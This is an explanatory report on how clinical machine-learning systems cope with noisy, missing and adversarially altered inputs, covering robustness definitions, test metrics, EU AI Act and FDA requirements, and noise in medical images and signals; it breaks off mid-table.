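# Robustness of clinical machine-learning systems to noisy, adversarial and incomplete inputs, and its tension with usability and interpretability

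## Clinical prediction systems and the meaning of robustness

Clinical machine-learning systems are computer programs that estimate something about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk or a likely response to treatment, using a rule derived from earlier patients' records. Developers fix this rule in advance, in a stage called training, using data that people have usually selected, cleaned and labelled. Clinicians then apply the finished model to new patients. Machine-learning papers call this stage "test time", "inference" or "deployment"; "time of use" is a plainer term that covers all three.

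The data that a clinical prediction system receives in use come from ordinary clinical work and are usually worse than its training data. Patients move during scans, notes contain slips and abbreviations, sensors lose their connection, and clinicians do not order a blood test that the model uses. Someone may also alter a file on purpose. Robustness is roughly the degree to which a system keeps working as intended despite such defects. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) observes that some models match or exceed experts on particular tasks, yet developers usually do not assess them prospectively or in a real clinical workflow, so the published performance figures leave out most of these disturbances.

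### From the patient to the screen

A woman arrives in an emergency department with a fever and a cough. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, a nurse measures her breathing rate and blood pressure, and a doctor types a short history and sends blood to the laboratory. Software collects this data, converts it into the format a model requires, and runs the model, which returns a probability of pneumonia. A screen then shows the doctor a number, a warning, or a heat map over the X-ray.

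Noise can enter during measurement. A patient who breathes during an X-ray may blur the image, and too low an exposure may leave it grainy. Data can also go missing at this stage. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) gives the example of an activity monitor with two motion sensors, whose accuracy can fall drastically if one sensor drops out because the hardware fails, the device saves power or the connection breaks. Recording the data then adds more errors and gaps. A tired doctor may leave out the "no" before "chest pain", or skip the smoking history because the patient is too breathless to give it, and the laboratory result may arrive an hour after the prediction.

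Anyone with access to the files that hold the film and the note can change them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) recommends protecting these files wherever a classifier could give somebody an incentive to cheat, using methods that prevent people from altering images or make tampering easier to confirm. Balendran and colleagues are less worried about the clinic because they think mostly developers and validators produce such manipulated inputs, and that patients and health professionals do not encounter them in practice. These positions can both be right, since somebody might gain from tampering even if clinics have not encountered it so far.

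Preprocessing is easy to overlook because nobody watches it. Software crops, shrinks and compresses the film, shortens the note to a fixed length and fills in missing laboratory values with estimates, a step called imputation. Xian, Baker and colleagues point out in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that accidentally deleting text or cropping images can change a model's behaviour much as deliberate manipulation does. The effect of imputation is subtler because the model receives a complete row of numbers and, unless the developers add a marker, nothing in that row distinguishes a measured value from an estimate. A defect at any of these stages may change the number on the screen, push it across an alarm threshold or shift the heat map, and the doctor has little chance of telling which stage caused it.

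A perturbation is any change to an input, accidental or deliberate, that leaves the patient's true condition unchanged. The clean input is the input before that change. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes or chooses to make the model err. The definition of a perturbation excludes changes in the disease itself because a model should respond to those. A good model should sometimes change its answer under perturbation too. If cropping an image removes the diseased part of the lung, the patient still has pneumonia but the evidence is gone, so the system should abstain, which means withholding its answer and passing the case to a person.

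### The main types of model

The same input defect causes different errors in different models. The simplest type of model is a risk score such as CURB-65, which doctors use to judge how severe a pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A miscounted breathing rate can change the total by one point at most, and anyone with the score sheet can find the error. A missing urea result is just as easy to notice, although someone still has to decide how to handle it.

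A decision tree sorts patients by a sequence of questions, such as whether the breathing rate exceeds a threshold. A tree ensemble, commonly a random forest or a gradient-boosted model, combines the outputs of many such trees, often hundreds. A small measurement error near one threshold can put the patient on the wrong branch in only some of the trees, so the combined output tends to change less than a single tree's would. However, no person can follow the whole calculation.

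Image networks are deep neural networks, which pass pixels through many layers of arithmetic with settings adjusted during training. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes many of the best-performing models as black boxes with millions of parameters. No single pixel has much effect on an image network's output, but thousands of tiny changes can add up, and adversarial perturbations exploit this. Large language models are also deep networks, trained on very large bodies of text to predict how a passage continues. Hospitals can use them to summarise notes or answer patients' questions. These models are a type of foundation model, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks. Because their input includes the user's own wording, even a paraphrase or a typing error is a perturbation.

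### A definition with four parts

In everyday speech robustness belongs to one thing alone: a coffee machine is robust if it rarely breaks down. Freiesleben and Grote argued in *Beyond generalization*, an article of 2023 in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, that the word needs more places than that when people apply it to machine learning. On their account something is robust only in relation to something else that changes. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the largest movement of the target that the people responsible will accept. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

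d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d measures the distance between the original target and the target after the change, and "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the modifier to the value m and observes the effect on the target. Robustness is therefore a causal property. It is also a yes-or-no property, and it fails if even one value of m pushes d past the limit.

A real classifier illustrates the four slots. Mamun and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on a public set of chest X-rays to separate pneumonia from normal films, and it reached 82% accuracy on its test films. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the grain of low-exposure films would make such a model less accurate. The target is accuracy over 1,000 films, and the modifier is random pixel noise. The domain runs from no added noise to the grain of the worst film the department would still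 accept, and the tolerance is a loss of two percentage points. The model classifies 820 of the clean films correctly. Suppose that at the noisiest setting it gets 40 of those films wrong but classifies 30 others correctly that it had previously got wrong (the 40 and 30 are invented). It then has 810 right answers, or 81% accuracy, which is within the tolerance, so the classifier is robust if no milder setting does worse.

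Now suppose the target is the answer each patient receives, and at most 1% of patients may receive a different one. With the same noise and the same classifier, 70 of 1,000 answers change (7%), so the classifier is fragile by this standard. A hospital that monitors average accuracy would not notice these changes, though a patient might reasonably object to a result that depended on the grain of her film.

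Widening the domain can also reverse the result. If the target is still accuracy, with the same two-point tolerance, but the domain now includes noise of equal strength that an attacker has computed against this particular model, an ordinarily trained network will probably fail. Balendran and colleagues describe such attacks as remarkably able to fool deep-learning models. Finally, the hospital may care about the heat map that accompanies the answer. Mamun and colleagues produced maps for their classifier with Integrated Gradients, among other methods. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports that Ghorbani and colleagues tested such maps under small perturbations and found that pairs of images that looked identical and had similar labels yielded radically different maps. A classifier's answer may therefore stay the same while the map offered to the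 doctor as an explanation changes.

"The model is robust" therefore means almost nothing on its own, and not everyone supplies the missing details. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) quotes an international standard on AI terminology that defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition would exclude every useful system, because some distribution of inputs will always make a given model fail. Freiesleben and Grote make the same point about universal domains. How strict the tolerance should be also depends on context, and they would allow much less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers.

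Xian and colleagues contrast two ways to choose the domain of inputs for testing the robustness of a model that reads patient records. A tester can allow every text within a fixed number of edits of the original, which is mathematically convenient but includes strings that nobody would type. Or the tester can start from misspellings and confused medical terms that occur in practice. Xian and colleagues prefer to set realistic priorities for each task, though they concede that the two approaches overlap. Their preference seems right for accidental noise, but less obviously so for deliberate attacks, since an attacker has no reason to stick to mistakes that clinicians commonly make.

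Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from generalisation. A model generalises, in the usual technical sense, if it makes few errors on new cases drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Robustness, by contrast, concerns how a model copes with change. They call generalisation necessary but not sufficient for robustness. "Necessary" is not quite right, because a program that labels every chest X-ray as normal passes any test of stability while missing every pneumonia. They put it better when they add that analysing robustness is only meaningful once a model generalises well enough.

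A model could pass validation at another hospital without being tested on manipulated files. Marconi and Cabitza treat such external validation as central evidence of robustness, and they found it in fewer than 4% of the machine-learning articles in leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023. But they define external validation by naturally varied data and expressly exclude data altered artificially or maliciously.

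Robustness is also closely related to uncertainty. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a target might move and weights each possible disturbance by its probability, whereas robustness treats every disturbance in the domain equally. A rare imaging artefact that ruins the prediction therefore breaks robustness but barely changes an overall estimate of uncertainty. Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness more useful for judging a model as a whole and uncertainty more useful for individual cases, where a doctor must decide how much to rely on one output. A working system can also use a good estimate of uncertainty to decide when to abstain.

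From here on, robustness means that a stated property of a system remains stable, within a stated tolerance, under stated changes to its input at the time of use.

### What researchers have tested

Balendran and colleagues studied what medical researchers mean when they call a model robust. They searched three databases, added a few records from elsewhere, assessed 729 papers in full and kept 274. From these they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and notion of robustness, and grouped the notions under eight concepts.

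| Concept | What varies | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | The input, by accident, during acquisition, handling or preprocessing | Blur, rotation, changed brightness or JPEG compression in images |
| Missing data | Which parts of the input are available | A feature that is missing for every patient |
| Adversarial attacks | The input, on purpose | Replaced medical terms or deleted adverbs in clinical notes |
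| Label noise | The correctness of the training labels | Treatment decisions used in place of diagnoses |
| Imbalanced data | How rare one outcome is | A COVID-19 data set in which 11% of patients died |
| Feature extraction and selection | Which features developers use and how reliably software extracts them | Ultrasound features under different contrast settings |
| Model specification and learning | Choices made while building the model | Different settings of the training procedure |
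| External data and domain shift | The population, task or care setting | Other CT scanners, radiation doses or patient sizes |

This report focuses on input perturbations, missing data and adversarial attacks, which all concern the input to a finished model. The remaining five are relevant only in places, for instance where a new scanner also produces noisier images.

Input perturbations were the most studied concept, accounting for 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least, with 15 (3%). The concepts studied differed greatly by data type. Missing data accounted for 20% of the combinations built on clinical records. Adversarial attacks accounted for 22% of those built on images and 7% of those built on physiological signals such as the electrocardiogram, and only one study tested such attacks on clinical notes. Studies of omics data, the large-scale measurement of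 genes, proteins and similar molecules, covered only five of the eight concepts.

Model type mattered in a similar way. Deep learning made up about half of all combinations (51.1%), and adversarial attacks appeared only there, in 15% of cases, or roughly 40 combinations. Balendran and colleagues attribute this to the nature of such attacks, which preserve what a person sees and therefore suit images better than tables. The reviewed studies did not test these attacks on risk scores or tree ensembles, so the review provides no evidence that such models withstand them.

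The percentages are an uneven measure of how much attention each concept receives. The supplement to *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* lists a 2022 paper that ran one small network on eight image datasets and addressed two of the concepts, so this one article may account for as many as sixteen of the 526 combinations. The search terms also favoured papers that use the words "robust", "noise" or "perturbation" over those that use "stability" or "reliability". The reviewers excluded papers that only proposed a new way to construct adversarial inputs, which lowers the count of adversarial work.

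The review's age is the more serious limit. Its database search ended on 1 March 2023, before most of the research on foundation models in medicine. When Balendran and colleagues searched again on 29 October 2024, using terms for such models, they found two eligible studies from titles and abstracts. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. For another third, the evidence was consistent performance across several data sets, which they consider a convenient proxy but no guarantee of robustness, because the relationships between the data sets are generally unknown. They found tests on deliberately shifted data for 5.9% of the models.

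Newer work has begun to fill this gap. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* applies graded levels of perturbation to several health tasks. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* adversarially audits 16 language models, starting from medical examination questions that the models had initially answered correctly. The eight concepts are still a useful outline of the field, but the shares describe research on an earlier generation of systems.

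### Interpretability, usability and three claims about their cost

Hospitals want several things from a model besides robustness, including interpretability, which *xMICD* (2026) describes as the ease with which people can understand how a model works. Interpretability can be inherent or post-hoc. A model is inherently interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, as with CURB-65 or a small decision tree, which Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* likens to a flowchart. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the prediction. LIME, a widely used example, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs similar to one patient's and reports the weights. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the regions to which the output is most sensitive. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model,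 and researchers use the term fidelity for how accurately it describes the model.

*xMICD* notes that even linear regression becomes hard to interpret when its features lack a clear meaning. A defence against degraded inputs that replaces a measured value with a derived or reconstructed one can therefore make the model's terms obscure, even if its formula stays readable.

Usability is how effectively and quickly the intended users can do their work with a system, and how acceptable they find it. It only partly overlaps with interpretability. A doctor may fully understand a score and still ignore it because she has to look up twelve values to calculate it.

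Many people suspect that more robust clinical machine-learning systems are less usable and interpretable. This suspicion includes at least three claims that need different evidence: that defences make models opaque, that interpretable models are more fragile, and that safeguards slow clinical work.

The claim about opacity comes from *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), which argues that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs perturbed to maximise its error, fundamentally changes what the model learns. Cresswell grants that in images the resulting features are often easier for people to interpret. In other kinds of data, the features that resist attack may not match anything a person would recognise, and there he expects behaviour that nobody can explain and less faithful post-hoc explanations. This is a position paper that explicitly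 sets out to collect harmful interactions, so it is useful for generating hypotheses but gives little indication of how often they hold.

Najafi, Pashanejad and Norouzi (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, report the opposite effect for fracture detection. They compared models' explanations with fracture regions marked by an orthopaedic surgeon, and the more robust models' explanations matched those regions more closely. The disagreement with Cresswell is smaller than it seems, because fracture detection is an image task and Cresswell concedes the point for images. The main open question is how robustness affects explanations for models that use records, signals and text.

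Sources claiming that interpretable models are more fragile are harder to find. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) comes closest. It recommends simple models as the primary choice in high-stakes clinical settings, but warns that they may oversimplify complex relationships and can mislead when the data violate their assumptions. These warnings concern how well a model fits the data, and extending them to degraded inputs requires further argument. One could argue that a score with five inputs loses a fifth of its evidence when one value is missing, while a model with two hundred inputs can rely on the rest. However, the five-input score also has only five values that could be wrong, and a clinician can check them all.

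Santa Clara University cites research that finds interpretable models lose fairly little accuracy in clinical settings, or that rejects the idea of a trade-off altogether. But a small gap on clean inputs could widen or reverse on noisy ones. Establishing whether interpretability reduces robustness requires testing models side by side on inputs with the same defects, and a few such tests exist. For example, the supplement to *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* lists a 2020 study of breast-cancer risk by Kakileti and colleagues that covers linear regression, other non-deep methods and deep learning, all with incomplete or inaccurate information.

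The closest support for the claim that safeguards slow clinical work is a general warning about poorly integrated systems. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025), which deals with emergency and critical care, warns that such systems may disrupt the workflow or add to alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to disregard warnings when there are too many. It does not attribute these problems to robustness measures in particular. Other papers describe drawbacks that do not directly take up clinical staff's time. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) notes that adversarial training needs extra computation and lowers accuracy, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* expects protected image files to be difficult to standardise across a whole health system.

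Safeguards could still cause delays. In their model specifications, Xian and colleagues allow a radiology assistant to refuse a scan if its quality is too low, and a pharmacy chatbot to refuse a patient who will not give enough information. Each refusal means more work for someone. Repeating a scan may take only a few minutes if the assistant refuses it while the patient is still in the scanner, but if the refusal comes the next morning, someone has to call her back for another appointment.

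## How robustness is measured and what regulators require

Once a hospital has decided what should stay stable and under which changes, it needs a number to compare with its tolerance. A tester usually runs the model on clean inputs, perturbs them, runs the model again and compares the two sets of answers. In the formulas below, n is the number of patients, y is a patient's true condition, f(x) is the model's answer on the clean input, and f(x′) is its answer on the perturbed one.

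### Accuracy, flips and worst cases

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy:

accuracy drop = share of patients with f(x) = y − share of patients with f(x′) = y

Researchers often calculate the same difference for AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it:

AUROC drop = AUROC on clean inputs − AUROC on perturbed inputs

AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Suppose noise adds 0.1 to every patient's predicted risk. The order stays the same, so AUROC does not drop, but every patient whose risk was just under 0.5 now triggers an alarm with a threshold of 0.5.

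The flip rate is the share of patients whose answer changes:

flip rate = number of patients with f(x′) ≠ f(x), divided by n

The flip rate can far exceed the accuracy drop, as it did for the grainy chest films. In another invented example, a yes-or-no model classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly on clean inputs. Noise turns 40 of the right answers wrong and 20 of the wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 90% to 88%, but 60 patients, or 6%, get a different answer. In general, if noise turns *a* right answers wrong and *b* wrong answers right among *n* patients, a yes-or-no model's accuracy falls by (*a* − *b*)/*n*, while its flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*.

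Because the flip rate compares the model's outputs only with each other, a hospital can measure it on last month's films before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish changes that introduce errors from changes that correct them.

Neither accuracy nor the flip rate identifies which patients the noise affects. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that on clean inputs the model flags 80 of them, along with 80 patients who do not have it. The same 40 spoiled and 20 corrected answers could then have opposite effects:

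| | Clean inputs | Noise that hides pneumonia | Noise that mimics pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 100 with pneumonia | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| Flagged, of 900 without pneumonia | 80 | 70 | 120 |
| Right answers | 900 | 880 | 880 |
| Changed answers | – | 60 | 60 |

The last two columns have the same accuracy and flip rate, but sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, is 50% in one and 100% in the other. A tester should therefore report flips separately by direction, or report the changes in sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag).

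All of this concerns one perturbation at a time. Worst-case accuracy covers a whole set D of perturbations, and people calculate it in two ways:

worst-setting accuracy = the lowest accuracy under any single perturbation in D

per-patient worst-case accuracy = share of patients whose answer is right under every perturbation in D

Suppose a model gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 patients. Blur makes 40 of those answers wrong, compression makes a different 40 wrong, and neither corrects any errors. Accuracy is 86% under each change alone, so the worst-setting figure is 86%. Only 820 patients get the right answer under both, so the per-patient figure is 82%. The worst-setting figure is suited to a hospital where one badly adjusted scanner affects every patient, while the per-patient figure is suited to measuring robustness against an attacker who can pick the most damaging change for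 each file. Both figures are probably too high when there are too many possible perturbations to test them all, because the tester may have missed the most harmful one.

For deliberate attacks, researchers usually report an attack success rate. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, define it as the fraction of perturbed inputs that cause incorrect predictions:

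attack success rate = number of attacked inputs with a wrong answer, divided by the number of attacked inputs

Other researchers attack only the inputs that the model first classified correctly, which changes the reported result. If an attack turns 450 of the 900 correct answers in the invented example into errors, its success rate among those 900 is 50%. If the tester attacks all 1,000 inputs and the 100 original errors remain, 55% of the answers are wrong, though the attack caused only 45 percentage points of that.

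The rate also depends on the attack, its strength and the task, so it can't be interpreted without all three. Balli and colleagues attacked a model that locates small inserts in CT scans of a plastic test object and scores their visibility on a four-point scale. A fast attack changed up to 75% of the visibility scores at intermediate strength. When it targeted the location, it succeeded in about 25% of cases with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. A slower attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, succeeded in close to half of cases on both tasks. A success may also be a shift of only one step on the visibility scale, which is much less serious than a missed tumour.

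Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. To measure it, a tester sorts patients into groups with similar predicted risks and averages the gap over the groups:

calibration error = Σ (patients in group ÷ n) × |average predicted risk in group − share of group with the condition|

Testers measure calibration error, the gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients who have the condition, on both clean and perturbed inputs and compare the results. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10%, and 20 of them have the condition, so the error is zero. If noise then raises the predicted risk to 18% for all of them, the error becomes 8 percentage points. A doctor who treats anyone above 15% would treat all 200 patients instead of none.

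### Triage and screening

The right measure of robustness depends on how people use the model's output. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, make the general point that screening, triage and confirming a diagnosis have different requirements for the population, the operating threshold and the consequences of each kind of error.

In triage, where patients are already ill and waiting, the worst outcome is that a grainy image sends an urgent patient to the routine queue. The most useful measure is therefore the flip rate across the urgent threshold under the worst conditions the department expects, counted separately for patients who lose priority and patients who gain it. If the software ranks the whole queue instead of splitting it in two, the drop in AUROC is also informative, because staff use the ranking.

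Accuracy and the overall flip rate are nearly useless in screening because very few people have the disease. For example, a model that finds 45 of the 50 cancers among 10,000 people screened has a sensitivity of 90%. If noise makes it miss 10 of those 45, sensitivity drops to 70%, but accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points and the flip rate is only 0.1%. False alarms should be counted separately, because if the noise also makes the model flag a further 1% of the 9,950 healthy people, the programme calls back about 100 of them unnecessarily. Robustness tests for screening models should therefore report the drop in sensitivity and in specificity at the threshold the programme uses. They should also report the calibration error if predicted risk determines when a person returns for screening.

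### Deriving the test from the intended use

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) distinguish "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". "Of what" refers to the system's performance. Testers measure this with a metric suited to the system's purpose, after establishing how well the finished model performs under standard conditions. "To what" refers to the perturbations, which depend on the use case, the data and the model. Like Freiesleben and Grote, they want a stricter tolerance for clinical decisions but give no figure.

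They also build on Freiesleben and Grote's four-part definition, but narrow the target to predictive performance. So they would not count an unstable heat map as a failure of robustness if the diagnosis stays the same.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two published tests of image networks for detecting disease to show how much the details of testing matter. One network was built to detect kidney cancer in stained tissue slides. Its developers trained it on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested it on slides from the University of Aachen. They ran six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each, tried two defensive training methods, and reported AUROC before and after, along with attack success rates. The other network was built to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on films from a hospital in Shenzhen, tested it on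 further films from Shenzhen and on an American collection, and reported only the AUROC on each. Both groups could describe their work as a robustness test, but the first measured resistance to adversarial attack and the second measured performance on images from another collection, so neither result can be inferred from the other.

Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to deployment, suggesting that tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology while the X-ray model has to cope with a new population. That seems too generous to the two studies, because people can also tamper with X-ray files and a pathology laboratory can change its staining. A hospital would probably want both tests for both systems. The American films also came from different patients, and the collection included other lung abnormalities. A fall in AUROC there may reflect those differences, whereas a perturbation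 test keeps the patient fixed and changes only the input.

Their scheme also considers the type of model. They suggest that a developer might prefer a simple linear classifier for its efficiency and interpretability, but that k-nearest neighbours may be more appropriate if the system has to deal with non-linear perturbations. They do not compare the two on clinical data. The example is also weak evidence that robustness conflicts with interpretability, since k-nearest neighbours classifies a patient by finding the most similar earlier patients, and a doctor can look at those cases.

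Xian and colleagues propose writing such choices down as a specification for each task and testing biomedical foundation models against it. The approach works for smaller models too. For software that moves chest films with suspected pneumonia to the front of a radiologist's queue, the specification might include grain up to the worst that radiographers accept, tilt up to the largest angle they leave uncorrected, and compression at the setting of the hospital's archive. Staff can find all three limits in their own records. The specification should also state what it leaves out, such as tampering, and who deals with that.

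The department can set its tolerance for flips according to the harm they cause. A film that wrongly loses its priority waits some hours longer, and the department decides that it can accept one such delay a month among its 300 monthly pneumonia films, a flip rate of 0.33% in the dangerous direction. Flips in the other direction only move a healthy patient up the queue, so the department might accept a rate of 2%, or about two films a day.

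Verifying a strict tolerance takes many films. If a tester perturbs k pneumonia films and sees no dangerous flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/k, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 300 therefore takes about 900 pneumonia films without a flip. With only 100, the rate could still be 3%, nine times the tolerance. The department can test fewer films if it knows how often the defect occurs. If only one film in ten is as grainy as the test assumes, one flip in 30 among the grainy films still means one delay a month, so 90 films without a flip would be enough.

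### The EU AI Act and its missing standards

Regulators could in principle set such tolerances themselves. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places demanding duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device rules require assessment by an outside body. *Article 15*, which the European Commission reproduces online, sets out the robustness duties in five paragraphs.

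Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

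Noise and missing data fit best under Article 15(4). It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, in particular those that come from its interaction with people or other systems. A motion sensor dropping out would be one such fault. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness under this paragraph, and sending unreadable films to a radiologist could presumably count as such a plan.

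Article 15(5) requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples and tampering with training data. A clinician who alters a film from her own department to justify a payment is probably not an unauthorised third party, so it is unclear whether the duty covers her, although the listed measures against adversarial examples are not limited to attacks by third parties.

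The five paragraphs of Article 15 contain no numerical threshold and no rule for a defence that raises robustness but lowers accuracy, as adversarial training often does. "As resilient as possible" would, if taken literally, favour the most robust version regardless of the drawbacks, while "an appropriate level" allows a balance. Articles 13 and 14 cover transparency and human oversight, and Article 15 sets no order of priority between its requirements and theirs.

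The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider who follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system complies unless someone establishes otherwise. Tamponi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Europe had adopted only one international document on robustness, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. It outlines three groups of methods for assessing neural networks. Statistical methods measure the loss of performance against an unperturbed reference set. Formal methods provide mathematical proofs, but only under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. The report does not cover risk scores or tree ensembles, so it offers little help to developers of interpretable models.

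ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 also defines robustness as performance maintained "under any circumstances". Balli and colleagues object that nobody can validate a system that broadly, and they too prefer a stated domain and tolerance. The ISO/IEC report's statistical methods already assume a limited drop in performance from a reference, which is a tolerance, but a provider who uses them still has to decide how large the drop may be.

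Tamponi and colleagues propose filling the gap in layers, with general standards that set the principles and terms, sector standards that list the relevant perturbations, and a public repository of tests and benchmarks that providers could add to. They point out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies already asks for specifications by sector and use where relevant. The repository is the more doubtful part, because companies have little reason to tell competitors how their products failed.

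The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, also cites the late establishment of national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems in education and employment, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include the two EU regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, apply from 2 August 2028. This later date applies to most clinical prediction software. However, Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, and a triage tool may be a medical device as well. In that case, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the device assessment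 procedure, but the clause on dates does not address the overlap.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The exemption could discourage improvement, because a company that retrains an old image network to withstand noise risks making a significant change and losing the exemption.

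Article 15 may not fully apply to medical devices even in 2028. The European Parliament and Council allowed the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

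### American guidance and the FUTURE-AI principles

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its most relevant document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which recommends what manufacturers should submit when they apply to market such software and how they should manage its risks over its life. An appendix covers usability evaluation. The FDA issued the document in January 2025 as a draft, "not for implementation", and had not finalized it by July 2026. The final version is on the B-list of the agency's guidance agenda, which covers documents it intends to publish if resources permit. Even the final version would be non-binding, so the document does not require manufacturers to meet a robustness threshold.

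The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future software changes in advance so that it doesn't have to apply again for each one. Retraining a model on noisier inputs could be such a change. This arrangement makes it easier for a manufacturer to improve an older model than the European rule on significant changes does.

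Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes the FDA's January 2026 revised guidance on clinical decision support, which explains the four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device and so be exempt from device regulation. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so an X-ray classifier remains a device. A program that reads laboratory values and routine vital signs may be exempt. The revision also dropped an earlier discussion of two factors that had counted against exemption, namely the degree of automation, with the risk that doctors trust it too readily, and the urgency of the decision.

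Another of the four criteria, from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. A transparent risk score can therefore avoid FDA review, including any questions about how the score behaves when a value is wrong or missing. The reasoning is presumably that a doctor who can follow the calculation will catch the error. This works for a miscounted breathing rate in CURB-65, but less well for an imputed value not marked as an estimate.

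The FDA is still collecting views on medical devices that use generative models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, has no legal force, but it brings together this report's three subjects. It is named after the initials of its six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Balendran and colleagues note that it treats robustness as essential, on a par with fairness and explainability. Giving the principles equal standing is a sensible way to discourage developers from attending to one and neglecting the rest. It is less helpful when the principles conflict. If one version of a fracture detector withstands more noise and another produces heat maps that radiologists find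 easier to read, the developer still has to choose which to release.

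## Noise in medical images and physiological signals

Noise in medical images and heart recordings depends on how the device works, so a model can tolerate noise from one device and fail on noise from another. This section covers noise from physics and ordinary handling, not adversarial changes chosen to do the most damage.

### How images degrade

X-ray detectors and CT scanners count photons, and the count varies at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the noise relative to the signal is 1/√N. This is 1% with 10,000 photons and 2% with 2,500, a quarter of the dose. Low-dose protocols therefore protect the patient but make the image grainier. A wrong exposure can make the whole image too dark or too pale. JPEG compression discards fine detail in small square blocks, whose edges show when the compression is strong.

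Patient movement blurs an ordinary X-ray. In MRI, even a brief movement can disturb the entire image, because the scanner records spatial frequencies line by line and computes the picture from all the lines together. According to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025), regular movement, such as breathing, leaves ghost copies of the anatomy, while irregular movement, such as that of the gut, leaves diffuse noise.

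Pathology slides vary in colour because laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows samples of the same tissue types from several hospitals, and those from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen.

### How heart recordings degrade

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin, usually from twelve viewpoints called leads. A normal beat has a small P wave, a tall and narrow spike called the QRS complex, and a broader T wave.

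| Disturbance | Usual cause | Effect on the recording |
|---|---|---|
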